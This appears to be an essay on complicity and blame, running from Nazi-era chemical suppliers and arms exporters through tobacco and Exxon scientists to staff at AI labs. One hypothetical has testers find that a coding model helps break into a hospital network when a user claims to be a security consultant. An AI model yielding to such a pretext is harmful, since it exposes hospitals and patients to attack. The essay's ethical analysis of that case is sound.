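The IG Farben tribunal convicted five men over slave labour: ter Meer, Carl Krauch, Otto Ambros, Heinrich Bütefisch and Walter Dürrfeld. Dürrfeld was the engineer in charge of building the company's plant at Auschwitz, and Ambros was a chemist who had helped choose the site. Both received eight years, the longest sentence in the trial. Most of the other directors escaped this charge by pleading necessity. They said the Nazi government had set their production quotas, assigned them forced workers and would have punished them for refusing. The majority of the judges accepted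 this defence except from men who had taken the initiative in getting or using the prisoners. Judge Paul Hebert dissented, arguing that the whole management board had known of the policy and approved it. Under the majority's approach, the technical men nearest to the work fared worse than most of the directors above them, because there was a record of what they had personally done.

Gerhard Peters, who managed Degesch, was more to blame than any Farben director on its board. JTA's *Supplier of Cyanide Used in Killing Jews at Auschwitz Acquitted* (1955) reported that a West German court found he had supplied at least 5,000 pounds of cyanide knowing that it was for killing people. The court still acquitted him, because nobody had conclusively proved that those shipments reached the gas chambers, and the SS officer who ordered them might have used them for something harmless. A 1953 change in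 German law also meant that helping with a failed attempt to kill was no longer a crime.

Peters had both knowledge and control, so his case adds a third requirement to the test, at least in criminal courts, where the prosecutor has to connect the supplier to a harm that happened. This requirement doesn't seem to affect how much we should blame him. He expected the gas to kill people and sent it, even if an SS officer poured it away afterwards.

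### Frans van Anraat

In the 1980s a Dutch dealer, Frans van Anraat, sold Iraq thiodiglycol, a chemical with civilian uses in inks and dyes. Saddam Hussein's government made mustard gas from it and used the gas against Iran and against Iraqi Kurds. In December 2005 a court in The Hague convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to fifteen years in prison. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the prosecution had not proved he knew that Iraq would use the chemical to destroy the Kurdish population, according to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*.

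An appeals court upheld both verdicts in 2007 and raised his sentence to seventeen years. It described him as "driven by naked greed", as quoted in Opinio Juris' *Dutch Court Concludes Anfal Campaign Wasn’t Genocide* (2007). The Dutch Supreme Court confirmed the conviction in 2009 but cut the sentence by six months because the case had been slow.

Van Anraat was therefore guilty of helping with one crime but not another, even though the deliveries were the same, because he knew about only the first. A court will ask what the supplier thought the customer was going to do, and it is not enough that the supplier knew the customer was dangerous.

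Van Anraat's knowledge also grew while he was selling, and a supplier who has an excuse for early shipments may have none for later ones. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed about 5,000 people. Van Anraat remained Iraq's only supplier of the chemical after the attack, and the Supreme Court treated this as evidence that he took part intentionally, according to JURIST's *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2009).

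Tesch's lawyer and van Anraat both argued that somebody else would have supplied the poison anyway. The presiding judge in The Hague, quoted in Dawn, said van Anraat could not rely on the claim that "this would have happened even without his contribution". The claim was probably also false for the years in which Iraq had no other supplier.

### The Heckler & Koch export trial

Between 2006 and 2009, the German gunmaker Heckler & Koch sold more than 4,200 G36 assault rifles and other weapons to Mexico. Germany had not licensed exports to four Mexican states where violence was severe, so company staff named other states as the destination. Some of the guns still went to those four states.

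After a ten-month trial, a court in Stuttgart acquitted three former Heckler & Koch executives in February 2019 and convicted two former employees. The two employees received suspended sentences of 22 and 17 months for exporting arms, or helping to export them, under licences the company had obtained by deception. The court also confiscated about €3.7 million from the company. Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the ruling in March 2021, according to DW's *Heckler & Koch to pay for illegal arms sales to Mexico* (2021).

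*Heckler & Koch fined over illegal arms for Mexico* (Knight, 2019) describes the two convicted employees as having largely administrative duties, which makes them sound like scapegoats. That description fits the woman, who was a clerk. But the man was a sales manager, according to *Gericht verurteilt Firma Heckler & Koch und Mitarbeiter wegen illegaler Exporte* (Öku-Büro, 2019), a press release by campaigners against the exports. The acquitted men were two managing directors and an earlier head of sales.

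The court acquitted the three because it had not been proven that they knew where the rifles were going, the local newspaper NRWZ reported. They had at least as much control as Weinbacher, but the Stuttgart judges would not treat a man's position in the company as proof of what he knew. By that standard, Weinbacher would probably have been acquitted too.

This caution is right in a criminal court, but it gives managers a reason not to ask. A managing director who suspects that his rifles are going to the wrong place but avoids seeing the paperwork is in a safer legal position than the clerk who types it. Lepora and Goodin would count his culpable ignorance as knowledge. The clerk's case also shows that junior employees can have control. The German government would not have licensed the sales without a statement of where the guns would end up, so whoever prepared a false one had some power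 over whether the guns left the country.

### Suppliers of ordinary goods in American law

Tesch's lawyer wanted the court to excuse anyone who sells a product with legitimate uses. American judges do not go that far, but they protect such sellers much more than the Hamburg court did.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed by an ISIS gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. The family said the companies had knowingly let ISIS recruit and raise money on their platforms, and that their recommendation algorithms had helped it find an audience. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in someone else's wrong, according to the court's summary on Justia. To be liable, a supplier must know about the wrong and give substantial help. Judges weigh the two together, so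 weak evidence of one requires strong evidence of the other.

The companies knew that ISIS was using their services, but they treated it like any other user, and their algorithms matched all content to likely viewers in the same way. The justices saw this as a failure to act, and found that the companies had no duty to remove customers they discovered using a service for illicit purposes. They thought building a platform was no more culpable than creating email or mobile phones.

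The justices in *Taamneh* took their framework from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). Linda Hamilton lived with a burglar for five years, kept the accounts of his stolen goods and typed his letters. After he killed a man during a break-in, an appeals court held her liable for the death, although she had not been there and nobody showed that she knew of any plan to kill. The justices approved of the result because a helper can take part in a criminal enterprise so deeply and deliberately that she aids everything it does. American law therefore protects people who deal with a wrongdoer at arm's length, but does not excuse them merely because their work is clerical.

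The Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to gunmakers in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025). Mexico had sued seven manufacturers and a distributor for continuing to supply dealers who, it said, were known to sell to drug cartels' traffickers. A US law shields gunmakers from most such suits unless they knowingly broke the law, so Mexico had to allege that they had aided the dealers' crimes. A lower court had let the claim proceed. Its judges imagined a manufacturer, a distributor and a dealer at the border, passing guns to ten customers, eight of them well-known cartel buyers. In their example, the manufacturer then tailors its advertising to the cartel and sends more guns.

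The justices unanimously found that Mexico had not alleged anything like this. The law firm Weil (2025) summarises the ruling as holding that merchants are not accomplices merely because they know some of their customers will misuse the goods. Mexico had not named the criminal dealers, or given reason to think that manufacturers paid attention to individual shops two levels down the supply chain. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity*, whose author had signed a brief supporting Mexico, says this was arguably a lot to demand so early in a case. That criticism seems fair, since much of the evidence about what manufacturers knew would be in their own files.

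The claim in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) looked much stronger than the one in *Taamneh*. Members of Falun Gong, a Chinese spiritual movement, sued Cisco and two of its executives over the Golden Shield, a surveillance system that they say Chinese officials used to find, arrest and torture believers. Justice Sotomayor's dissent recounts their allegations that Chinese engineers lacked the skill to build the system, that Cisco's chief executive met China's president to discuss it, that the company's marketing promised to adapt the technology to the campaign against Falun Gong, and that its engineers in San Jose designed and upgraded it. No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, Cisco built a product for a particular customer to use in a wrong it knew about, which the defendants in *Taamneh* did not do.

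The court dismissed the case in June 2026 without deciding whether anyone at Cisco was complicit. Six justices held that courts may not create new rights to sue under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims in federal courts. Eight agreed that the Torture Victim Protection Act, the basis for the claim against the executives, does not cover people who only aid torture. David Scheffer, who had supported the plaintiffs in a brief, complained in an article for CFR that the decision ruled out any effective examination of Cisco's conduct under federal law. The justices had also declined to consider whether an accomplice must want the wrong or only know about it. The ruling makes an engineer who builds a system like the alleged Golden Shield safer from this kind of lawsuit, but it does not affect whether she is to blame.

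### Munitions workers and farmers

Just-war theorists have argued over a similar line, though their question is whom soldiers may attack. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer allows attacks on munitions workers while they are in their factories, but not on the farmers who feed the army. His reason is that munitions workers make what soldiers need to fight, whereas soldiers need food to live, as everyone does.

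The philosopher Cécile Fabre challenged this in *Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War* (2009). Soldiers cannot fight without eating, so an army needs food as much as weapons. In her view, whether a worker is a legitimate target depends on how much she contributes to unjust killing and how responsible she is for doing so, rather than on what kind of thing she supplies. Most individual arms and food workers probably contribute too little to be legitimate targets.

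Fabre's view is the better account of blame. A cook who prepares meals for a unit that he knows is massacring villagers is more to blame than a fitter who makes shells that she reasonably believes are for defending the coast. Walzer's line between weapons and food is still useful as evidence of what people know, because anyone who makes a shell knows roughly what it is for, while a farmer who grows wheat seldom knows who will eat it. The same difference in knowledge is a good reason for American judges to treat email differently from a surveillance system built for one police force.

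### Three people at an AI lab

A general-purpose AI model is closer to wheat than to shells, because most people who use one want help with an essay or a spreadsheet. To apply the control-and-knowledge test to an AI lab, suppose the lab is about to sell access to a model that writes software. Its testers find that the model will help a user break into a hospital's network if he claims to be a security consultant. The manager responsible for the release reads their report and launches on schedule. Six months later, a criminal gang uses the model this way, and a hospital has to close its emergency department.

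**The manager who approves release** had control, because she could have delayed the launch, and unlike Weinbacher she left a record of what she knew. She is the most to blame of the lab's staff, but she does not fit the legal cases well. She knew of a weakness, whereas Tesch knew of a customer and van Anraat kept selling after Halabja. Under *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*, a claim that she aided the gang would probably fail, because the gang was an anonymous customer whom the lab treated like any other. She is better described as reckless, because she saw a serious chance that someone would do this and went ahead.

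**The engineer who trains the model** has more control than Drosihn had, although she too has the technical skill and no say over the release. She may decide which data the model learns from and how hard to train it to refuse such requests, and people above her may never check. She may also write part of the report that the manager reads. If she leaves the weakness out, her act is similar to that of the clerk who helped to falsify the export papers. If she reports it plainly and argues for a delay, she has used most of the control she has, and she would not be to blame under Stirling's test. Lepora and Goodin would still count her contribution as large, because the model's ability to break into networks is partly her work. They would judge her blame by whether she had good reason to think the release would be safe, and by what she did once she learned that it would not be.

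**The engineer who maintains the computing cluster** keeps the machines running for this model and for everything else the lab does. He could physically switch them off, but he has no authority to make that decision, just as Drosihn had no authority to lock the warehouse. He probably deserves little or no blame for what happened at the hospital, because he knew nothing about the weakness and had no say in the release. By Fabre's argument, his work is not harmless just because it is general, since a lab needs a cluster to train a model as an army needs food to fight. If he found out that the lab was hiding dangerous test results and kept quiet, he would be as much to blame as any colleague who did the same.

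The test works best for a fourth person, an engineer who adapts a model for one client. If a police ministry tells her it wants to identify dissidents, she knows who will do wrong and how, and she can refuse to build that feature or at least object before anyone builds it. The same is mostly true of staff who adapt models for armed forces, although a military client's purpose may be lawful.

### Where the test fails

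The test is easier to apply to the hospital example than to some other AI cases, because a gang eventually misused the model. Even there, the gang may not have existed when the engineer was training the model, whereas Tesch's customer was already killing people and Iraq was already at war. Someone who trains a general-purpose model cannot know what its users are doing, because it has no users yet. In some of the AI accidents that people fear, no human misuses the model. The system does something that nobody intended, so the engineer has not helped a principal wrongdoer.

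One solution is to treat the lab as the wrongdoer. If a company releases a model that it knows to be unsafe, the release is a wrong in itself, and staff who knowingly helped are complicit. The tobacco litigation worked this way, since smokers were never the wrongdoers. This approach removes the need to identify a user who did wrong, such as a gang, but it requires a standard for when a release is wrong, and people still disagree about that for AI models.

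Control also changes over time, and applying the test only at the moment of harm overlooks this. A lab that runs a model on its own computers keeps supplying it, so staff who learn of a serious misuse can still restrict it. They are then in van Anraat's position after Halabja. A lab that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run a copy, permanently loses this power. The manager who published the weights should not be less to blame because she made the model impossible to recall. Her blame should depend on what she knew, and what she should have found out, when she gave up control.

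Stirling's condition also clears too many people when a team shares control. Suppose that forty engineers at a lab all know a release is dangerous. If any one of them resigned, the lab would replace her within a month, so none was in a position to prevent the release, and each passes the test by which Drosihn was acquitted. Yet if twenty of them had refused together, the lab would have had to stop. Collins and de Haan's idea of unused influence gives a fairer answer, since each engineer could have talked to the others and found out how many agreed with her. An engineer who tried that and failed is much less to blame than one who never asked because she assumed it was pointless.

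## How are company scientists judged for what they knew?

A company's scientists are often the first people to learn that its product is harmful, so courts and ethicists judge them mostly by what they did with that knowledge. They usually credit a scientist who reports a danger to her managers, and they admire one who tells the public. They blame a scientist who helps hide the danger. They disagree about outside academics who take the industry's money.

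### Reporting a danger to managers

Victor DeNoble, a psychologist, joined Philip Morris in April 1980 to test nicotine on rats. The company wanted a substitute with nicotine's effect on the brain but not its effect on the heart. DeNoble later testified for the government in the federal racketeering case. In *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, he said he took the job because a tobacco company seemed to be asking him to make its product safer.

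At Philip Morris, DeNoble's rats learned to press a lever for nicotine, which suggested that the drug was addictive. He told his managers, and in 1982 he told corporate officers in New York. One officer asked why he should risk a billion-dollar industry on "rats pressing a lever". The company still let DeNoble send the study to *Psychopharmacology*, which accepted it. In July 1983, two months before it was due to appear, the research managers Jim Charles and Tom Osdene told him to withdraw it, and he did. Outsiders could not tell why. More than ten years later, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that he had withdrawn it "inexplicably".

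His managers had no such worries about another of his results. When DeNoble stopped giving nicotine to rats that had received it regularly, their behaviour did not change. Scientists then regarded withdrawal symptoms as a classic sign of addiction, so Charles described this finding as "most important" for the company. DeNoble said it was the only study his managers encouraged him to publish. Both experiments were honest, but someone who read only the second would have been misled about nicotine. The blame for that belongs to whoever decided which results to publish, which DeNoble did not control.

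DeNoble is harder to excuse for some of his other work. He found that nicotine and acetaldehyde, another chemical in cigarette smoke, were more rewarding to rats together than their separate effects would predict. In January 1982 he presented this to executives, who discussed using it to develop a product for South America. Osdene later asked him for the most rewarding ratio of the two chemicals, and DeNoble's team gave a preliminary answer of one to one. DeNoble also sketched a filter for controlling such chemicals, though a colleague thought it might reduce carcinogens too. He said he did not know whether the company had ever used any of this in a cigarette.

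A scientist usually deserves credit for reporting a danger internally, because managers can then remove it. She deserves less credit if she has reason to think they will exploit it. After the talk about South America, DeNoble had some reason to think so. He may therefore deserve more blame for what he told his employer than for what he failed to tell the public, although he is best known for the study he had to withdraw.

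### Helping to obscure the danger

Charles and Osdene knew what DeNoble knew and had power over him, so they are more to blame than he is for the missing paper, even if they were passing on an order. DeNoble recalled Charles telling him that managers in New York thought the timing was wrong. Judge Kessler later found that the tobacco companies had "suppressed research" (Los Angeles Times, *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*), but the managers who suppressed it were not defendants.

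The industry also had an institution that obscured the danger without suppressing anything. In the "Frank Statement" of 1954, the cigarette companies promised to pay for research into smoking and health. The committee they set up to do this became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. A board of outside scientists advised it on grants, and its scientific director was Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist who had once run the forerunner of the American Cancer Society. Little thought heredity explained much of cancer, and maintained until his death in 1971 that nobody had proved smoking caused it.

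Little probably believed what he said, which made him more useful to the companies than a liar. We can still blame him for his ignorance, because a scientist with his training and access could have reconsidered after the US Surgeon General's report of 1964, if not before. He also ran a body whose existence suggested that it was still an open question whether smoking caused cancer.

The council's "Special Projects" were less innocent. In its proposed findings for the racketeering case, the Department of Justice (2003) alleged that lawyers recommended and administered these projects with the companies' approval. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* describes similar studies that law firms paid for directly, on whether genes, stress or low-protein diets affected health. A scientist might do such a project well, but if she knew that lawyers had picked the topic to draw attention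 away from cigarettes, she was helping to mislead people.

No court punished the council. The 1998 settlement with the states required the companies to close it, but Kessler's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* did not apply to it, and the D.C. Circuit removed it and another trade body from the case.

### Academics who took the industry's money

The council also gave ordinary grants to more than a thousand university scientists, many of whom worked on basic biology with little connection to smoking. K. Michael Cummings and colleagues surveyed scientists the council was funding in 1989, and most respondents believed that smoking was addictive and caused serious, often fatal, diseases. These scientists were not deceiving anyone about their own results.

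Bero reports that industry-funded research tends to favour the sponsor but is not consistently worse in quality than other research. This suggests that much of the bias comes from which questions the sponsor asks and which answers it publishes. Philip Morris also considered whether a grant would make the company more credible. A grantee who knew this, and who thought smoking was deadly, was lending her reputation to a fraud. By Lepora and Goodin's account, she was complicit in a very large wrong, though her contribution was tiny. I think she is far less to blame than Charles or Osdene, since turning down the money would have made little difference to the council.

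Historians who testify for cigarette companies help in a different way. The companies now say that everybody knew smoking causes cancer, so they don't need historians to deny it. They argue that a smoker who got ill has only herself to blame, and a historian can support this by showing the jury old newspaper articles from her home town about the dangers of smoking. *Big Tobacco and the Historians*, an article in The Nation by a historian who had turned down such work, reports that by early 2010 forty historians had testified for the industry and three against it.

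Tobacco companies paid their witnesses well. Michael Parrish charged $110 an hour for research and $400 an hour at trial, though he also thought smokers should take more responsibility. Kenneth Ludmerer said he earned "maybe $500,000" in total and had hoped the industry would lose. That hope would lower his score for shared purpose, but his testimony helped the companies as much as if he had wanted them to win.

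Experts on both sides were paid, so the better complaint against these historians is that they left out important evidence. Louis Kyriakoudes, one of the three who testified for smokers, studied the testimony of eighteen industry experts in 27 trials. He found that they barely mentioned the cigarette companies when they told the history of the cigarette. They cited newspaper warnings but did not look at the companies' archives, which show how hard the industry worked to make people doubt those warnings. Kyriakoudes had a stake in this argument, but anyone can check whether a witness used the archives.

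Two people in the same article show what a careful academic could have done. Richard Abrams, a Berkeley historian, was tentatively sympathetic to the industry's case for the years after 1965. He asked to see the companies' files before testifying, and when their lawyers offered only a selection, he refused the job. Birte Pfleger was a graduate student earning $25 an hour to search old newspapers. She found glamorous cigarette advertisements as well as health warnings, but the professor who had hired her wanted only the warnings. She asked what the work was for and never got a proper answer. Pfleger deserves hardly any blame, but a professor who relies on a selection of evidence he has not checked when he testifies deserves a good deal. Unlike a lawyer, he cannot say he was only arguing a client's case, because an expert witness swears that the opinion is his own.

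### Going public

Jeffrey Wigand, a biochemist, was head of research at Brown & Williamson from 1989 until the company fired him in 1993. In a deposition in November 1995, he said that the company's chief executive, Thomas Sandefur, had often said the firm was in the nicotine delivery business. Sandefur, one of the seven executives who had told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive, denied Wigand's account. Brown & Williamson sued Wigand for breaking his confidentiality agreement, and its investigators compiled a 500-page dossier on his private life. CBS feared a lawsuit and held back an interview with him for months before broadcasting it in February 1996.

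People rightly admire Wigand for this, but it is less clear that they should blame scientists who did not do the same. If speaking out takes heroism, most people would stay silent. Wigand kept quiet while he had the job, and he agreed to stay quiet afterwards partly to keep health insurance for his daughter. DeNoble testified to Congress in April 1994, ten years after leaving Philip Morris. That February, he had told Food and Drug Administration investigators that a secrecy agreement bound him.

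The companies made speaking out riskier, which reduces scientists' blame for staying silent and adds to the companies' own. Even people outside the companies faced pressure. Tobacco lawyers subpoenaed the unfinished book of Robert Proctor, the first historian to testify against the industry. Kyriakoudes, who told The Nation that "harassment is effective," cut back to one or two trials a year after at least seven depositions.

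Still, smoking was killing several hundred thousand Americans a year during DeNoble's decade of silence. A scientist who knows of a danger that large should do more than wait for a subpoena. She can do so without going on television, by writing down her objection, refusing to sign a misleading report, or asking a lawyer which regulators she may talk to. If she tried none of these, she deserves some blame, even if she could not afford to lose her job.

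### What Exxon's scientists forecast

Unlike DeNoble, Exxon's scientists published much of their work. They were also making forecasts, whereas cigarettes were already killing people when DeNoble did his experiments on rats.

In 2015, journalists found internal memos showing that Exxon scientists had warned managers about global warming since 1977. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested how good the company's forecasts were. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers for every projection of global temperature that came with an assumption about carbon dioxide. Twelve documents qualified: seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five scientific papers from 1985 to 2003. These contained 16 projections, because some graphs had separate lines for high, middle and low emissions. Exxon scientists had built or run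 the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic partners. The other four came from outside research that they had passed on to managers.

Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019. Their simplest test was the rate of warming per decade. This can be unfair to a good climate model whose users guessed wrongly about how much coal and oil people would burn, so they also calculated how much warming each model predicted for a given push from greenhouse gases:

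iTCR = F × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the warming and ΔF is the change in forcing, meaning the extra heat that the atmosphere traps, in watts per square metre. F is the forcing from doubling carbon dioxide, about 3.7. The result, the implied transient climate response, is roughly the warming to expect by the time carbon dioxide has doubled. Where a document gave no forcing, they estimated it from the starting and later concentrations of carbon dioxide, C₀ and C₁:

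ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C₁ / C₀)

Suppose one forecaster expects carbon dioxide to rise from 340 to 410 parts per million and predicts 0.6°C of warming, while another expects it to reach 450 and predicts 0.9°C. Both forecasts imply about 2.2°C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide, so the forecasters disagree only about emissions.

Supran and colleagues counted a projection as accurate if the difference between it and the observations was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also gave each projection a skill score, on which a perfect forecast scores 100 percent and a forecast no better than assuming that temperatures would stay the same scores zero.

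| Test | Accurate, of 16 projections | Accurate, of 12 graphs and tables | Average skill, all projections | Average skill, Exxon's own models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warming over time | 10 (63%) | 10 (83%) | 67% | 72% |
| Warming for a given forcing | 12 (75%) | 9 (75%) | 67% | 75% |

Exxon's projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade. Eighteen projections by academic and government scientists averaged 0.19°C, with a skill score of 69 percent. The forecasts that NASA's James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent on the simpler test. Exxon's scientists also predicted that human-caused warming would first be detectable in 2000, give or take five years. The UN's climate panel announced in 1995 that it had detected such warming.

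This is strong evidence that Exxon's scientists were as good as their peers, though the 63 to 83 percent range is a slightly odd measure because a forecaster who admits to a lot of uncertainty passes more easily. Two of the projections that failed had no error bars. A 1982 projection narrowly failed despite a skill score of 82 percent. Supran and Oreskes had given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies. Their critics have not always been disinterested either. Supran and Oreskes complained that a critique of their earlier work drew on a contributor whom ExxonMobil had paid, without disclosing the payment (Supran 2020).

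### Are the forecasters to blame, or the people who contradicted them?

Nobody in 1982 could have known that the projections would turn out so well, so their accuracy does not show what managers knew when they read them. But managers did know what their own experts thought, and none of those experts ruled out warming from burning fossil fuels. In 1988 an internal Exxon memo proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. Lee Raymond, the chief executive, said in 1999 that climate projections rested on "completely unproven" models or on "sheer speculation".

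Exxon's defence is that it hid nothing. A spokesman told Scientific American that the company's research had led to nearly 150 papers, more than 50 of them peer-reviewed and public, and that its understanding had developed along with everyone else's. The claim about publication is largely true. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) say in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that Exxon chose not to disclose its findings, but this is true only of the internal memos. The highest-scoring projection, at 99 percent, was in a 1985 paper by Martin Hoffert and Exxon's Brian Flannery.

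This defence helps the scientists much more than the executives, because if the research was good enough to publish, Raymond had little excuse for dismissing it.

Hoffert, a New York University physicist, was a paid consultant to Exxon from 1981 to 1987. In *Written Testimony* (2019) to a House subcommittee, he said he had taken part on the condition that the research be published in peer-reviewed journals. He hoped that papers by Exxon scientists would make the subject less polarised and might persuade the company to invest in other kinds of energy. He called the company's later denial "immoral", though he said he could not see into its managers' hearts. According to Inside Climate News' *Former Exxon Scientists Tell Congress of Oil Giant's Climate Research* (2019), Ed Garvey, a geochemist who had measured carbon dioxide from an Exxon tanker, told the same hearing that Exxon dropped his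 project after oil prices collapsed in 1982, and closing a research programme to save money is not in itself deceptive.

The executives who contradicted the research deserve most of the blame, because they controlled what the company said and could have asked its scientists. The forecasters deserve credit for getting it right and publishing their findings. But few readers of a newspaper advertisement would ever see the *Journal of the Atmospheric Sciences*, so publishing in journals is no longer enough once a scientist knows that her employer is telling the public the opposite of what she found. Hoffert says the denial campaign greatly distressed him, but he was still writing papers with Exxon colleagues in the 1990s. He may have reasonably thought that more good science was the best answer, but a short letter to the newspapers that carried the advertisements would also have helped.

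### George the chemist, Joseph Rotblat and the case against weapons research

Weapons scientists cannot usually be accused of hiding what their product does. Their question is whether to do the research at all.

Bernard Williams's *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) has the best-known example. George, a chemist with small children and poor health, cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George strongly opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who will pursue the research much more eagerly. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, seems to require George to take the job. Williams doubted this was right. He thought each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, and that asking George to set aside his deepest commitments whenever doing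 so would have better consequences attacks his integrity.

George's argument is better than Frans van Anraat's claim that someone else would have supplied Iraq, because George can say that his refusal would make the harm worse. But his refusal would make it worse only if he works more slowly than his rival. If he does the job properly, the weapons arrive just as fast, so he would have to secretly do it badly while taking the salary. Few people who accept a job for George's reason plan to do that, and even fewer would manage it after some years among colleagues who admire good work.

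Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had a better reason to build a weapon, and he stopped when that reason no longer applied. He joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos in early 1944 because he feared Germany would build an atomic bomb and thought the Allies needed one to deter Hitler from using it. When he learned late that year that the Germans had abandoned their attempt, he asked to leave, and he left on Christmas Eve. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going. He later campaigned against nuclear weapons and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

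Rotblat's departure did not noticeably delay the bomb. If blame depended only on the difference a person makes, he would get little credit for leaving. Kutz's view explains better why people admire him, since he ended his intentional participation in a project whose justification he no longer accepted. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat recalled that some colleagues wanted to see whether the bomb would work before they debated its use, and that others thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan. Saving lives was a serious reason to stay, even if it was wrong, but the colleagues who wanted to see the bomb work first were only postponing the debate until they could no longer do much about its outcome.

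The philosopher John Forge goes further than Rotblat, arguing in *Designed to Kill* (2013) that weapons research is wrong even in a good cause. A weapon is a means of harming people, so anyone who designs one needs a justification. Forge concludes that even defence against an aggressor cannot provide it, because a design outlasts the war it was meant for and its designer can give no assurance about who will use it later. Mikhail Kalashnikov said he had designed his rifle to defend the Soviet Union, but militias and child soldiers have since carried it all over the world.

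One reply is that refusing to do weapons research also has foreseeable victims, because if only aggressors do it, their neighbours will be unable to defend themselves. And if a designer cannot know that her weapon will do more good than harm over the next century, she also cannot know that it will do more harm than good. Forge can answer that the burden of proof falls on the person who supplies the means of harm. That answer is convincing for a scientist who designs rifles for export with no particular enemy in mind, but much less so for Rotblat in early 1944, when he had good reason to fear a German bomb. I think he was right both to join the Manhattan Project and to leave it.

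### Industry money in AI research

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares tobacco and technology funding of research. Cigarette companies had paid for research to improve their image, to influence universities and the questions scientists asked, and to find sympathetic academics they could use. The paper argues that large technology companies were doing the same. It found that more than half of the AI faculty at four leading universities whose funding could be identified had received money from these companies.

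The comparison is historically useful because it shows that an industry can shape a field without corrupting anyone in it, but it is incomplete as an accusation. The cigarette companies set up their council in response to evidence that their product killed people, and used it to dispute that evidence. A technology company that pays for a doctoral student's work on computer vision may just want to hire her. Abdalla and Abdalla documented who received money but did not show that it changed the recipients' findings.

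Bak-Coleman and colleagues come closer to showing how it might. They describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds honest academics whose views already suit it and doesn't interfere with their work. The council's grantees fit this description well, as does Little. They also argue that technology companies suppress unwelcome internal research. Four Meta employees gave Congress documents to support their allegation that the company hid research about risks to children in virtual reality. Meta replied that any deletions were to protect children's privacy. Another of their examples is Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

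In a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta researchers accepted results with up to a 10 percent probability of arising by chance. A study of the 2020 election, which Meta conducted with academics, found that people who left the platform were less likely to vote for Trump. The probability of getting such a result by chance was 1.5 percent, but it rose to 7.6 percent after a correction for the number of things the study had tested, and the result no longer counted as significant. It would have counted under the well-being study's 10 percent threshold. The correction was good practice, so the example does not prove that anyone cheated, but it shows how a company could make benefits easier to find than harms without falsifying anything. Most of the evidence concerns social media, so it is weaker support for claims about the labs that build the most capable AI models.

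*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) examines Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and argues that competition can leave ethics teams in place while reducing their influence on decisions. It relies on company documents and public reports, so it cannot show what happened to any particular warning. If its argument is right, a safety researcher at such a company may, like DeNoble, report a danger to people who have already decided what to do.

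### When is an AI evaluator like a tobacco scientist?

People at AI labs do work that relates to the danger in very different ways. A researcher who makes models more capable is in something like George's position if she thinks the work is dangerous and hopes to do it more carefully than her replacement would. She should be able to say what she does differently. Forge's argument does not show that she is doing wrong, since she is not designing a means of harm, but his point about designs that outlast their purpose applies to any method she publishes. A safety researcher is more like DeNoble when he took the job to make cigarettes safer. She too should notice if her employer mainly wants her results for another purpose.

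An evaluator who tests a model for dangerous abilities would resemble the tobacco scientists Charles and Osdene only if she suppressed or softened a finding. It would not be enough that a lab pays her or that the model turns out to be dangerous.

Suppression is easy to recognise. For example, a test shows that a model can help a beginner make a dangerous virus, and the evaluator leaves the result out of the report or tells a junior colleague to. Softening is harder to recognise. Suppose volunteers who used the model did better than those who didn't, and a gap that large had a 3 percent probability of occurring by chance. The team ran ten such tests, and a simple correction for that number raises the figure to 30 percent, so the evaluator writes that the model gave "no significant help". If she had planned the correction in advance and applies it to every result, she has done her job, though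 she should still report the original gap. If she chose it after seeing the result because a manager wanted to launch on Friday, she has softened the finding. Her report would read the same either way, so a reader would need to know her reasons and see her records to distinguish the two cases.

An evaluator can withhold some details without suppressing her finding. Publishing the model's instructions for making the virus would add to the danger, but she can publish her conclusion and give the details to a government agency.

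The harm that DeNoble's employer was hiding had already happened to millions of smokers. An AI evaluator's findings usually concern a harm that is only forecast, such as someone making a virus with the model's help. This makes it harder to say how much damage a suppressed finding does, but it also makes the finding more important. Doctors could count lung cancers without help from Philip Morris, whereas outsiders have no deaths to count before an AI disaster and may not have access to the model.

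Scientists who publish unfavourable results let customers and regulators judge the danger for themselves, and so avoid concealment, the wrong for which tobacco scientists deserve most blame. Managers also cannot then say that they did not know. But managers who release the model anyway are still responsible for the release, and staff who helped to build it still contribute to whatever it does. A lab can also publish a few bad results to make people trust it about the rest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues complain that Facebook has published studies of measures that reduced hate speech but, as far as they know, none of measures that failed.

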